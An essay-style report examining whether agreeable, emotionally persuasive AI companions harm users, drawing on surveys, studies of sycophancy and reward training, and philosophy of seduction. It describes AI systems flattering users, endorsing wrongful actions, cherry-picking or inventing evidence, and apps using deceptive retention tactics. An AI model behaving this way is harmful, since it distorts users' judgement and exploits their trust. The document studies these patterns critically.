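# Whether Agreeable, Emotionally Persuasive AI Companions Harm Human Flourishing

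## AI companions and the case against them

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Critics hold that software built to agree with people and keep them talking manipulates them, weakens their control over their own lives and leaves them worse off. Defenders reply that companions comfort lonely people who knew what they were choosing. Words such as manipulation, autonomy and friendship have several meanings in this dispute, and the two sides often measure harm against different alternatives, so definitions matter almost as much as evidence.

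### From companion apps to general assistants

Some companions are dedicated apps. Replika offers a single character and advertises it as "the AI companion who cares". Character.AI hosts millions of characters made by its users, from invented lovers to historical figures. But people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, which companies sell mainly for work and study. They could do the same with the personal agents of 2026, which run errands through a user's accounts.

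Researchers define "AI companion" differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, reserve the term for chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, though they add that people sometimes form relationships by accident with systems they had opened for work. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The wider definition is better for studying harm, because most of the use seems to happen outside dedicated apps. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, surveyed American adults who used AI for some social or emotional purpose. In the past six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. That gap is very large, though somewhat inflated, since the researchers recruited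 people who already used language models "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot" and may have missed those who use only a companion app.

### How companies earn money from companionship

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of six popular apps including Replika and Character.AI, lists three main sources of revenue: subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Each rewards long use in a different way. Advertisers pay for attention, so longer conversations bring in more money directly. Users have to be in the app to make in-app purchases. Flat monthly subscriptions are less straightforward, because every message uses computing power that the company pays for, and heavy users pay no more than light users. But the company needs subscribers to renew, and people tend to renew subscriptions to apps they have grown attached to.

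Some apps charge users in ways that resemble mobile games. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that every app it covered had its own virtual currency, which users spend on items for the character or on more and better generated content. A virtual currency obscures how much real money users have spent, and it tends to leave a small unspent balance that gives them a reason to come back. One app, Linky, also lets users spend the currency on random draws of cards of varying rarity, a form of gambling. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described limits on dialogue, which the study treats as an early way of charging for interaction itself.

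Companies can also design a chatbot's replies to increase engagement. Knox and colleagues give the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users, whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. Makers of general assistants get a similar result by adjusting them towards the answers that people rate highly. The evidence of how far these incentives shape companies' decisions is partly in internal records. In September 2025 the American consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they "monetize user engagement" and how they test for harm to children. The orders were part of a general study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

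### Who uses them

Estimates of use vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media, estimated in 2025 that 52% of US teenagers talked to AI companions at least a few times a month, according to Knox and colleagues. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises Common Sense Media's next census, which covered 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, although the popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. This figure includes use for homework help as well as for companionship. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot".

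A survey of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, produced a higher figure. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and also used it either as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That group includes a boy who asks ChatGPT the night before a chemistry test whether his grades will be all right, though he may not be using it as a companion.

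*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the largest recent survey of young people. Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Among those with AI friends, opinions of the relationship varied widely by country; almost half of Australians rated it as high quality, compared with 12% of Poles. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

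Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers cautioned that this correlation could arise in several ways. Lonely people may turn to AI, time with AI may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a move to a new town, may lead to both. Researchers cannot separate these explanations with a survey taken at a single point in time. The same problem applies to the JED Foundation's finding that students who used AI while in distress had worse mental health. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest influence in both directions.

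Adults use companions too. The Elon researchers estimate that 27% of American adult internet users turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. The share is 38% among people aged 30 to 49 and 14% among those over 65. This broad category includes people who use a chatbot to amuse themselves. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, questioned 1,000 users in this category, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points. Among these users, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Some 31% considered their AI a friend, 53% did not, and 15% said it was more complicated. Romance is more common among the young. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University found that 10% to 15% of young adults with a human partner also had an ongoing relationship with an AI one.

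### Worse off than what?

On the usual philosophical account, which Knox and colleagues adopt, something harms a person if it leaves them worse off overall than they would otherwise have been. If W(c) is how well a person's life goes with the companion, and W(b) is how well it would have gone on the baseline (the life they would otherwise have had), the companion harms them when W(c) is less than W(b), and the size of the harm is W(b) − W(c). Theories of a good life address what W should include, but even once that is settled, whether the companion counts as harmful can depend on the baseline.

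Suppose Dana spends two hours most evenings talking to a companion, and such an evening goes moderately well for her, say 5 out of 10 (the numbers are invented). If she would otherwise have been out with friends, at 7, the companion has left her two points worse off. If she would have sat alone and brooded, at 3, it has done her good. If she would have scrolled through short videos, also a 5, it has made no difference. The companion and the conversation are the same in all three cases.

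For young people, an evening on social media may be the most realistic comparison. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents said they often or always scroll when lonely, and those who scroll rated it about as helpful as those who see a friend rated seeing one. But Gallup could not tell whether AI companionship adds to human company or replaces it, and choosing a baseline for any particular user requires knowing which.

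A single evening is also too short a period to judge by. Suppose Dana has no friends nearby. Without the companion, she would spend her evenings alone, each worth 3, until loneliness drove her to join a choir, after which each would be worth 7. With the companion, each evening is worth 5, for a total of 500 over 100 evenings. If she would have joined the choir after 30 evenings, her total without the companion would have been 30 × 3 + 70 × 7 = 580, so the companion has harmed her even though it improved each of those 30 evenings. If she would have joined after 60, her total would have been 460, so the companion has benefited her. The break-even point is 50 evenings. A companion can therefore relieve loneliness each night and still do harm over a year, if the loneliness would have pushed the person towards something better. How often it would have done so is an empirical question, and the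 answer surely differs between a healthy student and a housebound widower.

Knox and colleagues use another baseline, in which the same person has a more responsibly designed companion. It is useful for judging makers because it compares what they did with what they could have done. It is also demanding, since a companion that lifts Dana from 3 to 5 would count as harmful if a better one would have lifted her to 6. That is in tension with the same paper's statement that merely failing to benefit someone is not harm. From here on, the baseline is life without the companion unless the text names another.

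Harming someone is different from wronging them. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary, and never mentions or acts on what it contains, wrongs the friend without making the friend's life worse in any way the friend could notice. The same can happen with AI companions. Suppose an app falsely tells a user that his companion character will be deleted unless he stays online tonight. He stays, misses a party, and so avoids the food poisoning that everyone who went gets. He is better off on balance, but the company still wronged him by lying. Harm can also occur without wrong, as when honest and careful advice turns out badly.

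The distinction between harming users and wronging them is not perfectly sharp. Knox and colleagues count deception and reduced autonomy as basic harms, alongside lower emotional well-being and poorer human relationships, so on their list a deceived user is worse off in one respect even if nothing else goes wrong. The distinction still affects what evidence can show. If users in a trial end up happier, that counts against a claim of harm, at least where happiness is what matters, but a company that lied to them still wronged them.

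### The two arguments

Some critics of AI companions begin with tragedies, including suicides that families have blamed in part on companions. The general argument below is meant to cover ordinary users as well.

1. Makers build companions to agree with their users and to attract them.
2. Companions therefore move users by means other than reasons.
3. Influence of this kind weakens users' autonomy, their capacity to govern their lives by beliefs, desires and choices of their own.
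4. It also crowds out or spoils goods that a flourishing life needs, human friendship above all.
5. So companions harm their users.

Suppose Tom has quarrelled with his sister. His AI companion tells him that he was right, that she does not deserve him, and that it looks forward to their talks. Tom feels better. He has learned nothing new about the quarrel, but he is surer of his side and has less reason to ring her. The next evening he opens the app again. Critics see their whole argument in this example, and some users have noticed parts of it themselves. In the Elon survey, 35% said their AI at times agreed with them too much, and 27% said it at times wanted to keep them talking. If the critics are right, a companion can harm users even when they enjoy every conversation with it.

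The conclusion also assumes, though critics often don't say so, that Tom would have had more autonomy and better relationships without the companion. Otherwise, the companion did not make him worse off in the ways described in steps 3 and 4.

The defenders' argument is just as short.

1. Many people who use companions are lonely or distressed, and would not otherwise have had better company.
2. Companions comfort them.
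3. They know that they are talking to software, and they choose to do it.
4. A person who knowingly chooses something that comforts them, and gives up nothing better for it, is neither harmed nor wronged.
5. So companions do not harm or wrong these users, and they benefit many of them.

Defenders can also cite survey answers. In the Elon sample, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after using AI, 16% said they felt worse, and 6% said it at times discouraged them from talking to other people. One respondent relied on AI for social needs because of "a very isolated life due to my health conditions". Another compared the relationship to friendship in some ways but added, "AI doesn't care about me". For people like these, the natural comparison is with an evening alone, whereas critics usually have in mind someone like Tom, who could ring his sister.

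Defenders stress that users know they are not talking to a person. Most critics would grant this, but they doubt that users know how the replies influence them, or that knowing would be enough to stop that influence.

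## Agreeableness and sycophancy

Critics begin by claiming that makers build companions to agree with their users. But a companion can be agreeable in several ways, some of which mislead nobody.

### Four ways of being agreeable

Suppose that after the quarrel Tom writes to his companion that his sister has missed their father's birthday dinner two years in a row, that she has never cared about the family, and that he is going to block her number. Here are four agreeable replies.

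| Kind of agreeableness | Example reply | What must be true for the reply to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "I'm glad you told me. Shall we talk it through?" | Nothing about the quarrel |
| Acknowledging a feeling | "It sounds as if that really hurt." | Tom is hurt |
| Endorsing a belief | "You're right, she has never cared about any of you." | His sister does not care about the family |
| Endorsing an action | "Blocking her is the right thing to do." | Tom has good reason to cut her off |

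Whether Tom is right about his sister and whether he should block her are separate questions. She may not care about the family, and blocking her may still be a mistake, perhaps because she drives their father to hospital. Or Tom may have misjudged her, and a few weeks of silence would do them both good anyway. A companion's warmth is also separate from whether it agrees with him. It could kindly point out that it has heard only Tom's side, or it could answer "Correct. Block her" without any warmth.

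Sycophancy means affirming a user's views, feelings or actions whether or not the affirmation is warranted, so a companion that agrees with a user is not necessarily sycophantic. Tom's sister did miss the dinner, and a companion that accepts this is not flattering him. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) test language models by labelling each claim a user makes as valid, refuted, contested, unverifiable and so on. They count agreement as a failure only where the claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Strongly challenging a true claim is a separate mistake.

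A single reply rarely shows whether a companion is sycophantic, because a sycophantic companion and an honest one give the same answer whenever the user is right. Presenting both sides is a better test. Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot will probably agree with a user who suspects that films are getting longer, and also with one who suspects the opposite. To test Tom's companion, someone could give it his sister's account of the quarrel and see whether it takes her side too.

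A chatbot can flatter users without agreeing with what they say. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the answer "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the statement but affirms the person. Tests that check only for agreement with false facts don't detect this, and users may not notice it either, or may welcome it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots and separates three facets of sycophancy. People thought well of excitable chatbots but not of obsequious ones, and the more sycophantic they found a chatbot, the more empathetic they tended to find it.

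### How preference training produces sycophancy

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. Developers then adjust it to give answers that people like. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same message and choose one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

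The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to choices. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. Solving the formula for the gap in scores gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)). If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41 in favour of agreement.

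Training can turn this small gap into a strong tendency to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the process, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours answers with higher rewards. If there are only two possible answers, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of 1.5^β. A model that initially agreed half the time would agree 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

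Training does not always push towards agreement when most raters prefer it. Suppose that one in ten of the agreeing answers to Tom is vicious and loses to a correction 99 times out of 100, while the rest win 60% of the time. Raters still prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but agreeing answers score about 0.09 lower than corrections on average (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09), so very gentle training would push towards correction. Harder training favours the best-scoring answers, which are the milder agreeing ones, so it would push towards agreement again.

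Real raters lean towards agreement, though less than the usual explanation of sycophancy suggests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although raters also favoured truthful answers. Bhattacharjee's team at Meta examined three sets of human choices. When two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the sets and about 52% in the third, so the 60% in the example is realistic for some data. But much of this preference came from cases where the user was right.

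Tom's case is closer to the claims that the Meta team classed as moral or interpersonal and invalid. For these claims, people on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers to their own questions, preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a set of judgements from annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer was preferred 2 points more often. This difference fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the message themselves, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. If the conjecture is right, a companion app that learns from its own users' ratings is especially at risk of becoming sycophantic.

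Shapira and colleagues also used publicly available reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers to messages that contained a mistake. For roughly 30% to 40% of the messages, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers to each of these messages and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of answers generated. On the remaining messages, the same procedure reduced sycophancy. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the topic and on who did the rating.

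Developers now also use AI models as raters, and can introduce the bias through the instructions they give them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for supportiveness, its criteria rewarded answers that "validate their views". They picked 20 such sets of criteria that seemed likely to favour sycophancy and trained a small model on them. The trained model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that favoured the opposite values.

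### Whether warmth brings sycophancy with it

Companion makers want warm characters, so it matters whether a model can be warm without flattering users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations, making them warmer in style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten answers, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

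On average, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and nearly 12 when they mentioned feeling sad. In one example, a user who feels low says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. This is a bad result for AI companions, since people often turn to them when sad.

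Retraining in any style can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same answers. These cold models did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models had not simply become less capable, since they kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a drop in knowledge in the smallest one.

Other experiments suggest a looser connection. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used written instructions to make two older models warmer. One set of instructions raised a Llama model's score on a mathematics test from 39% to 65% but halved its score on medical reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found that instructions did less damage than training, and less consistently. Sycophancy was harder to reduce. Even with the best instructions, it was 89% in one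 model and 77% in the other. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 13 models played characters of varying agreeableness. Nine were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters, while one of the others was sycophantic every time.

Most of the models in these experiments were small or old. The results show that warmth training can make a model sycophantic, and often does when nobody takes care to prevent it, but they do not show that a warm companion has to flatter.

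### How often models side with users

Cheng and colleagues published the best-known comparison between models and people as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026. They used three sets of messages to measure how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do.

The first set contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People affirmed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third contained 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed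 47%. Overall, the researchers report that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which seems to mean percentage points, since it is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human answer was that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

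Sycophancy varies widely among newer models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, the newest of which were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 26 models in the third quarter of 2026 and found that they gave sycophantic answers 9.4% of the time on average, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). Eleven models were below 5%, and the highest rate was 25.5%.

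Low scores on one test do not mean the problem is disappearing. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London, which found that users could quickly talk popular models out of established climate science. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report, covers a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half had faded, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including sycophancy.

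Companions also usually know something about the user, unlike models in a test. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other person made little difference. The profiles and messages were artificial and the models were general-purpose, so these figures are weak evidence of how often any particular companion app flatters its users. They do show that the rate can be close to zero, so heavy sycophancy is hard to excuse as a limit of the technology.

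### What flattery does to users' judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what that person had done. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model whose replies expressed either approval or disapproval of their behaviour. Participants in all three experiments then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

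In the live conversations, people whose model endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more in the right than people whose model disapproved, a difference of 25%. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 62% and 43% for feeling in the right and 28% and 21% for willingness to take these steps. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read or heard criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

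Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model's competence and integrity more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" even though it was only echoing them. A company that judges its model by ratings and return visits would therefore see sycophancy as an improvement.

One of the experiments is relevant to the four kinds of agreeableness because it varied tone and content separately. Some replies were warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like, but tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up, so the harm came from the endorsement. In another experiment, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it was an AI trusted it less, but the reply influenced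 them just as much. This is a problem for the defenders' argument, which relies on users knowing that they are talking to software.

However, the experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. They therefore cannot separate the effect of flattery making people surer of themselves from the effect of criticism making them doubt themselves. If the baseline is life without the companion, Tom would not have received criticism from a machine. His wife might have criticized him, or he might have gone to bed angry.

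Another weakness of the live experiment as a test of judgement is that nobody established who was in the wrong in the participants' own conflicts. The model that always disapproved must therefore sometimes have been unfair, and an innocent person who apologises after unfair criticism has not judged better. The experiments with imagined conflicts avoid this problem if one accepts the forum's verdicts. All three experiments measured intentions straight after one exchange, whereas a study of sycophancy and close relationships, discussed later under the practice of friendship, followed people for three weeks.

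### Why unconditional agreement carries no information

Suppose Tom has no idea whether he was in the right, so his odds are 1 to 1. He asks a friend who would side with him 90% of the time if he were right and 30% of the time if he were wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the friend's agreement multiplies Tom's odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so he should be 75% confident that he was right. If the friend had disagreed, that would have multiplied Tom's odds by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, and his confidence should have fallen to 12.5%.

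Now suppose he asks a companion that sides with him 95% of the time, both when he is right and when he is wrong. Its agreement multiplies his odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so he should stay at 50%, however enthusiastic the reply. If he trusts its agreement as much as the friend's, he will go to 75% on no evidence. If he also treats five such replies as independent opinions, he will reach odds of 243 to 1.

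A companion can also mislead by choosing which evidence to mention. Batista and Griffiths analyse a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample, when the chatbot actually picks them to fit the user's guess. They prove that the average belief in each hypothesis across many such users stays the same, but each user grows more certain of their first guess. If 60 out of 100 users start with a wrong guess, about 60 end up sure of a wrong answer.

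They tested this idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them over three rounds, with a chatbot supplying new examples. Most people guess something like "increasing by two", but the rule was that all the numbers were even. Of those who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5% discovered it, and the group's average confidence fell by 57 points out of 100, as it should when a guess keeps failing. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, only 5.9% discovered the rule, and confidence rose by 5 points. Results were about the same with a chatbot instructed to confirm every guess. The puzzle is abstract and has no real stakes, but the experiment shows that a model can mislead people without flattering them.

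Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extend the argument to long conversations. They wanted to explain how heavy users became convinced of delusions, which this report covers later under severe harm. Their model applies equally well to Tom wondering whether his sister cares about him. In this example she does, and Tom starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she does. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

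1. Tom voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to his confidence in it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, such as a forgotten birthday or flowers when he was ill. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With some fixed probability, the chatbot replies sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the opinion Tom has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully.
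4. Tom updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply changes Tom's odds by a factor of 1.5, so he becomes 99% sure that his sister does not care once he has heard 12 more replies for that view than against it. If the early replies happen to favour this false view, he voices it more often, and the chatbot then supports it more often. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with a fully sycophantic one. The risk was clearly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

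Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the risk but did not remove it. A companion could mention every birthday Tom's sister forgot, never mention the flowers, and still make only true statements.

These are simulations, and Tom, the "ideal" reasoner of the title, is ideal only in his arithmetic. He wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial, and he never consults anyone else. The researchers therefore also simulated a user who knows how the chatbot works and only has to estimate how often it flatters. This user went wrong much less often than Tom. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, the user still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. More frequent flattery was less dangerous because the user noticed it.

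Probability theory limits the risk to this second user. A reasoner with a correct picture of the source is right at least 99% of the time when 99% sure, so someone who starts undecided has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, averaged over the levels of flattery they thought possible. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from misplaced trust. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small risk can still matter with hundreds of millions of users, and real users are not ideal reasoners. The result is still a practical reason to tell people how much a companion flatters, which is more useful than telling them only that it is a machine.

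### Accepting a person and endorsing a claim

Defenders of AI companions can object that validation does people good. Therapists accept their clients without judging them, and the psychologist Carl Rogers made this "unconditional positive regard" central to his method. Someone who feels ashamed or alone may need acceptance before they can think about anything else. If unconditional acceptance helps in therapy, it could also help when it comes from an AI companion.

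The usual reply is that a therapist accepts the client but not everything the client believes. Rogers's kind of regard can be unconditional because it involves no judgment. Tom would be mistaken to treat it as evidence about whether his sister cares about him. A companion's agreement with his belief about her is useful to him only if the companion would not have agreed had the evidence pointed the other way. A companion can offer everybody the first two kinds of agreeableness in the earlier table, but it needs grounds for the last two. Sometimes there are good grounds. A woman who doubts her decision to leave a violent husband may need to hear that she is right, and telling her so is not sycophancy.

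Acknowledging someone's hurt is different from taking their side, but listeners do not always notice the difference. Tom could easily hear "that must have hurt" as "she was wrong to hurt you", just as the participants took neutral replies for approval. A companion that only avoids explicit endorsement may therefore still leave him surer of his side. To prevent that, it would probably have to do more, such as ask what his sister might say about the dinner. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

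The harm from an unwarranted endorsement also depends on what the user will do with it. If a widower says that his late wife would have loved the new curtains, the companion can agree without harming him. Agreeing with Tom is riskier because he is about to block his sister's number. A sensible companion could let the widower's remark pass and question Tom's plan, much as a tactful friend would. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but they leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

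## Seductiveness and its relation to harm

Critics say makers build companions to attract users as well as to agree with them. A user may open the app again the next evening partly for the flattery, but also because he enjoys its jokes or likes the way it asks about his day.

### What seductiveness is

Seductiveness is the power to draw a person into wanting more of something through its appeal rather than through reasons. LaChance Adams notes in *Simone de Beauvoir and the Ethics of Seduction* that the word "seduction" comes from the Latin for leading astray, and that people apply it to politicians, advertisers and cult leaders as well as to lovers. The definition used here does not assume that seduction leads people astray, because that would make seductive companions bad for their users by definition. Tillman, in *Ethical Seduction*, likewise argues that seduction is neither good nor bad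 in itself, and adds that people sometimes want to be swept off their feet.

Rational persuasion works differently, because it gives a person reasons to weigh. Suppose Dana downloads a companion because a friend says it is good for practising Spanish. She will lose interest if its Spanish turns out to be poor. The boundary is blurred, since enjoyment is itself a reason, and Dana may sensibly judge that a pleasant hour is worth having. A rough test of whether she is responding to reasons is whether the pull would fade if she decided that her evenings with the companion were not worth it.

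Seductiveness differs from charm, manipulation and addiction. Charm pleases people but need not make them want more. A diner can find a waiter charming and never think of him again. Manipulation is something one party does to another, usually wrongly. A chocolate cake can be seductive without manipulating anyone, while nagging and guilt trips are common forms of manipulation that have no appeal. Addiction is a condition of the person that normally involves losing control and damaging the rest of one's life. Many people find novels seductive without being addicted to them, and a smoker can be addicted to cigarettes he no longer enjoys.

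### When seduction wrongs someone

In a 2005 paper, the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that the wrong in manipulation and deception has little to do with autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulators still leave the choice to the other person, and usually depend on that person making it. Second, autonomous people would not reject all such influence, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. People on early dates hide their faults and act fascinated by stories that would normally bore them, and few love affairs would begin if they didn't.

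In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler (2012) reply with a case from Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer* that Buss also discusses. Johannes makes Cordelia believe that he loves her, then abandons her once she has fallen for him. She thought she was choosing freely, but Johannes was not the man she believed she was choosing. Martin and Strudler propose that the deeper a person's mistake about the facts, the less autonomous the choice, unless the mistake is the person's own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus knew he might be wrong about the route to India, so his decision to sail was still autonomous.

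On this view, much depends on what a user believes. If Dana thinks her companion misses her when she is away, she is in something like Cordelia's position. If she knows a company designed it to be appealing, and tries it anyway, she is more like Columbus. But Martin and Strudler add that a seducer can wrong someone without deceiving them, by stirring desires that the person struggles to control. They compare this to offering a drink to a struggling alcoholic.

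Eric Cave, in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* (2014), tries to explain what is wrong with seduction that involves no lies or threats. His main example is Ross Jeffries, a pickup artist who gets a waitress to remember past feelings of attraction, then uses hypnosis and conditioning to attach those feelings to himself. Cave contrasts him with a suitor who arranges to spend time with someone doing what they both enjoy, hoping a bond will form. The suitor tries to offer what the other person already wants, whereas Jeffries changes what the waitress wants without giving her a reason.

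Cave argues that this is wrong because it changes a person's motives without appealing to reason. Neither part is wrong by itself, since any good argument can change a person's motives, and lovers often arouse each other without appealing to reason. But Cave thinks people should not undermine one another's capacity to reflect on their motives and to keep, drop or reorder them. Jeffries undermines this capacity because his method gives the waitress no chance to consider whether to want him. Other moral considerations can outweigh this principle, but it applies even when the person comes to no harm. Buss's lovers do not violate it. When they feign interest in a date's stories, for example, they give the date an apparent reason to like them, though a false one.

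Cave admits that his account misses some cases. Suppose Pat has doubts about Sam and resolves to abstain from sex with Sam for a month. One evening Sam sets out to charm Pat, and keeps touching Pat until Pat's desire overwhelms the resolution. Sam has only strengthened a desire that Pat already had, so Cave's principle does not condemn the seduction, although it seems wrong. Cave concludes that seduction is probably wrong for different reasons in different cases.

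Companions could resemble any of these seducers. One that talks well about Dana's favourite films is like the suitor. One that gives affection at random intervals, so that she keeps checking for it, is closer to Jeffries. Now suppose Dana has decided to be in bed by eleven, and at five to eleven her companion begins a story she badly wants to hear. This companion is like Sam. It hasn't lied to her or conditioned her, and she already wanted its company, but it has helped to defeat a decision she made for good reasons. Cave's principle therefore doesn't cover what may be one of the most ordinary ways for a companion to go wrong.

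### Seduction by machines

Pataranutaporn and Mahari, in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, argue that people who worry about AI think too much about subversion, in which systems escape human control, and too little about seduction. In a million ChatGPT conversation logs, they found that sexual role-play was the second most popular use. They doubt that people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with something so alluring, "especially when for many the alternative is nothing at all".

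Having no alternative makes an offer hard to refuse but does not make it bad. A patient can validly consent to the only treatment for an illness. If a user's only alternative to an AI companion is nothing, the companion is also more likely to leave them better off than they would otherwise be. The users whose consent is most doubtful may therefore have the most to gain.

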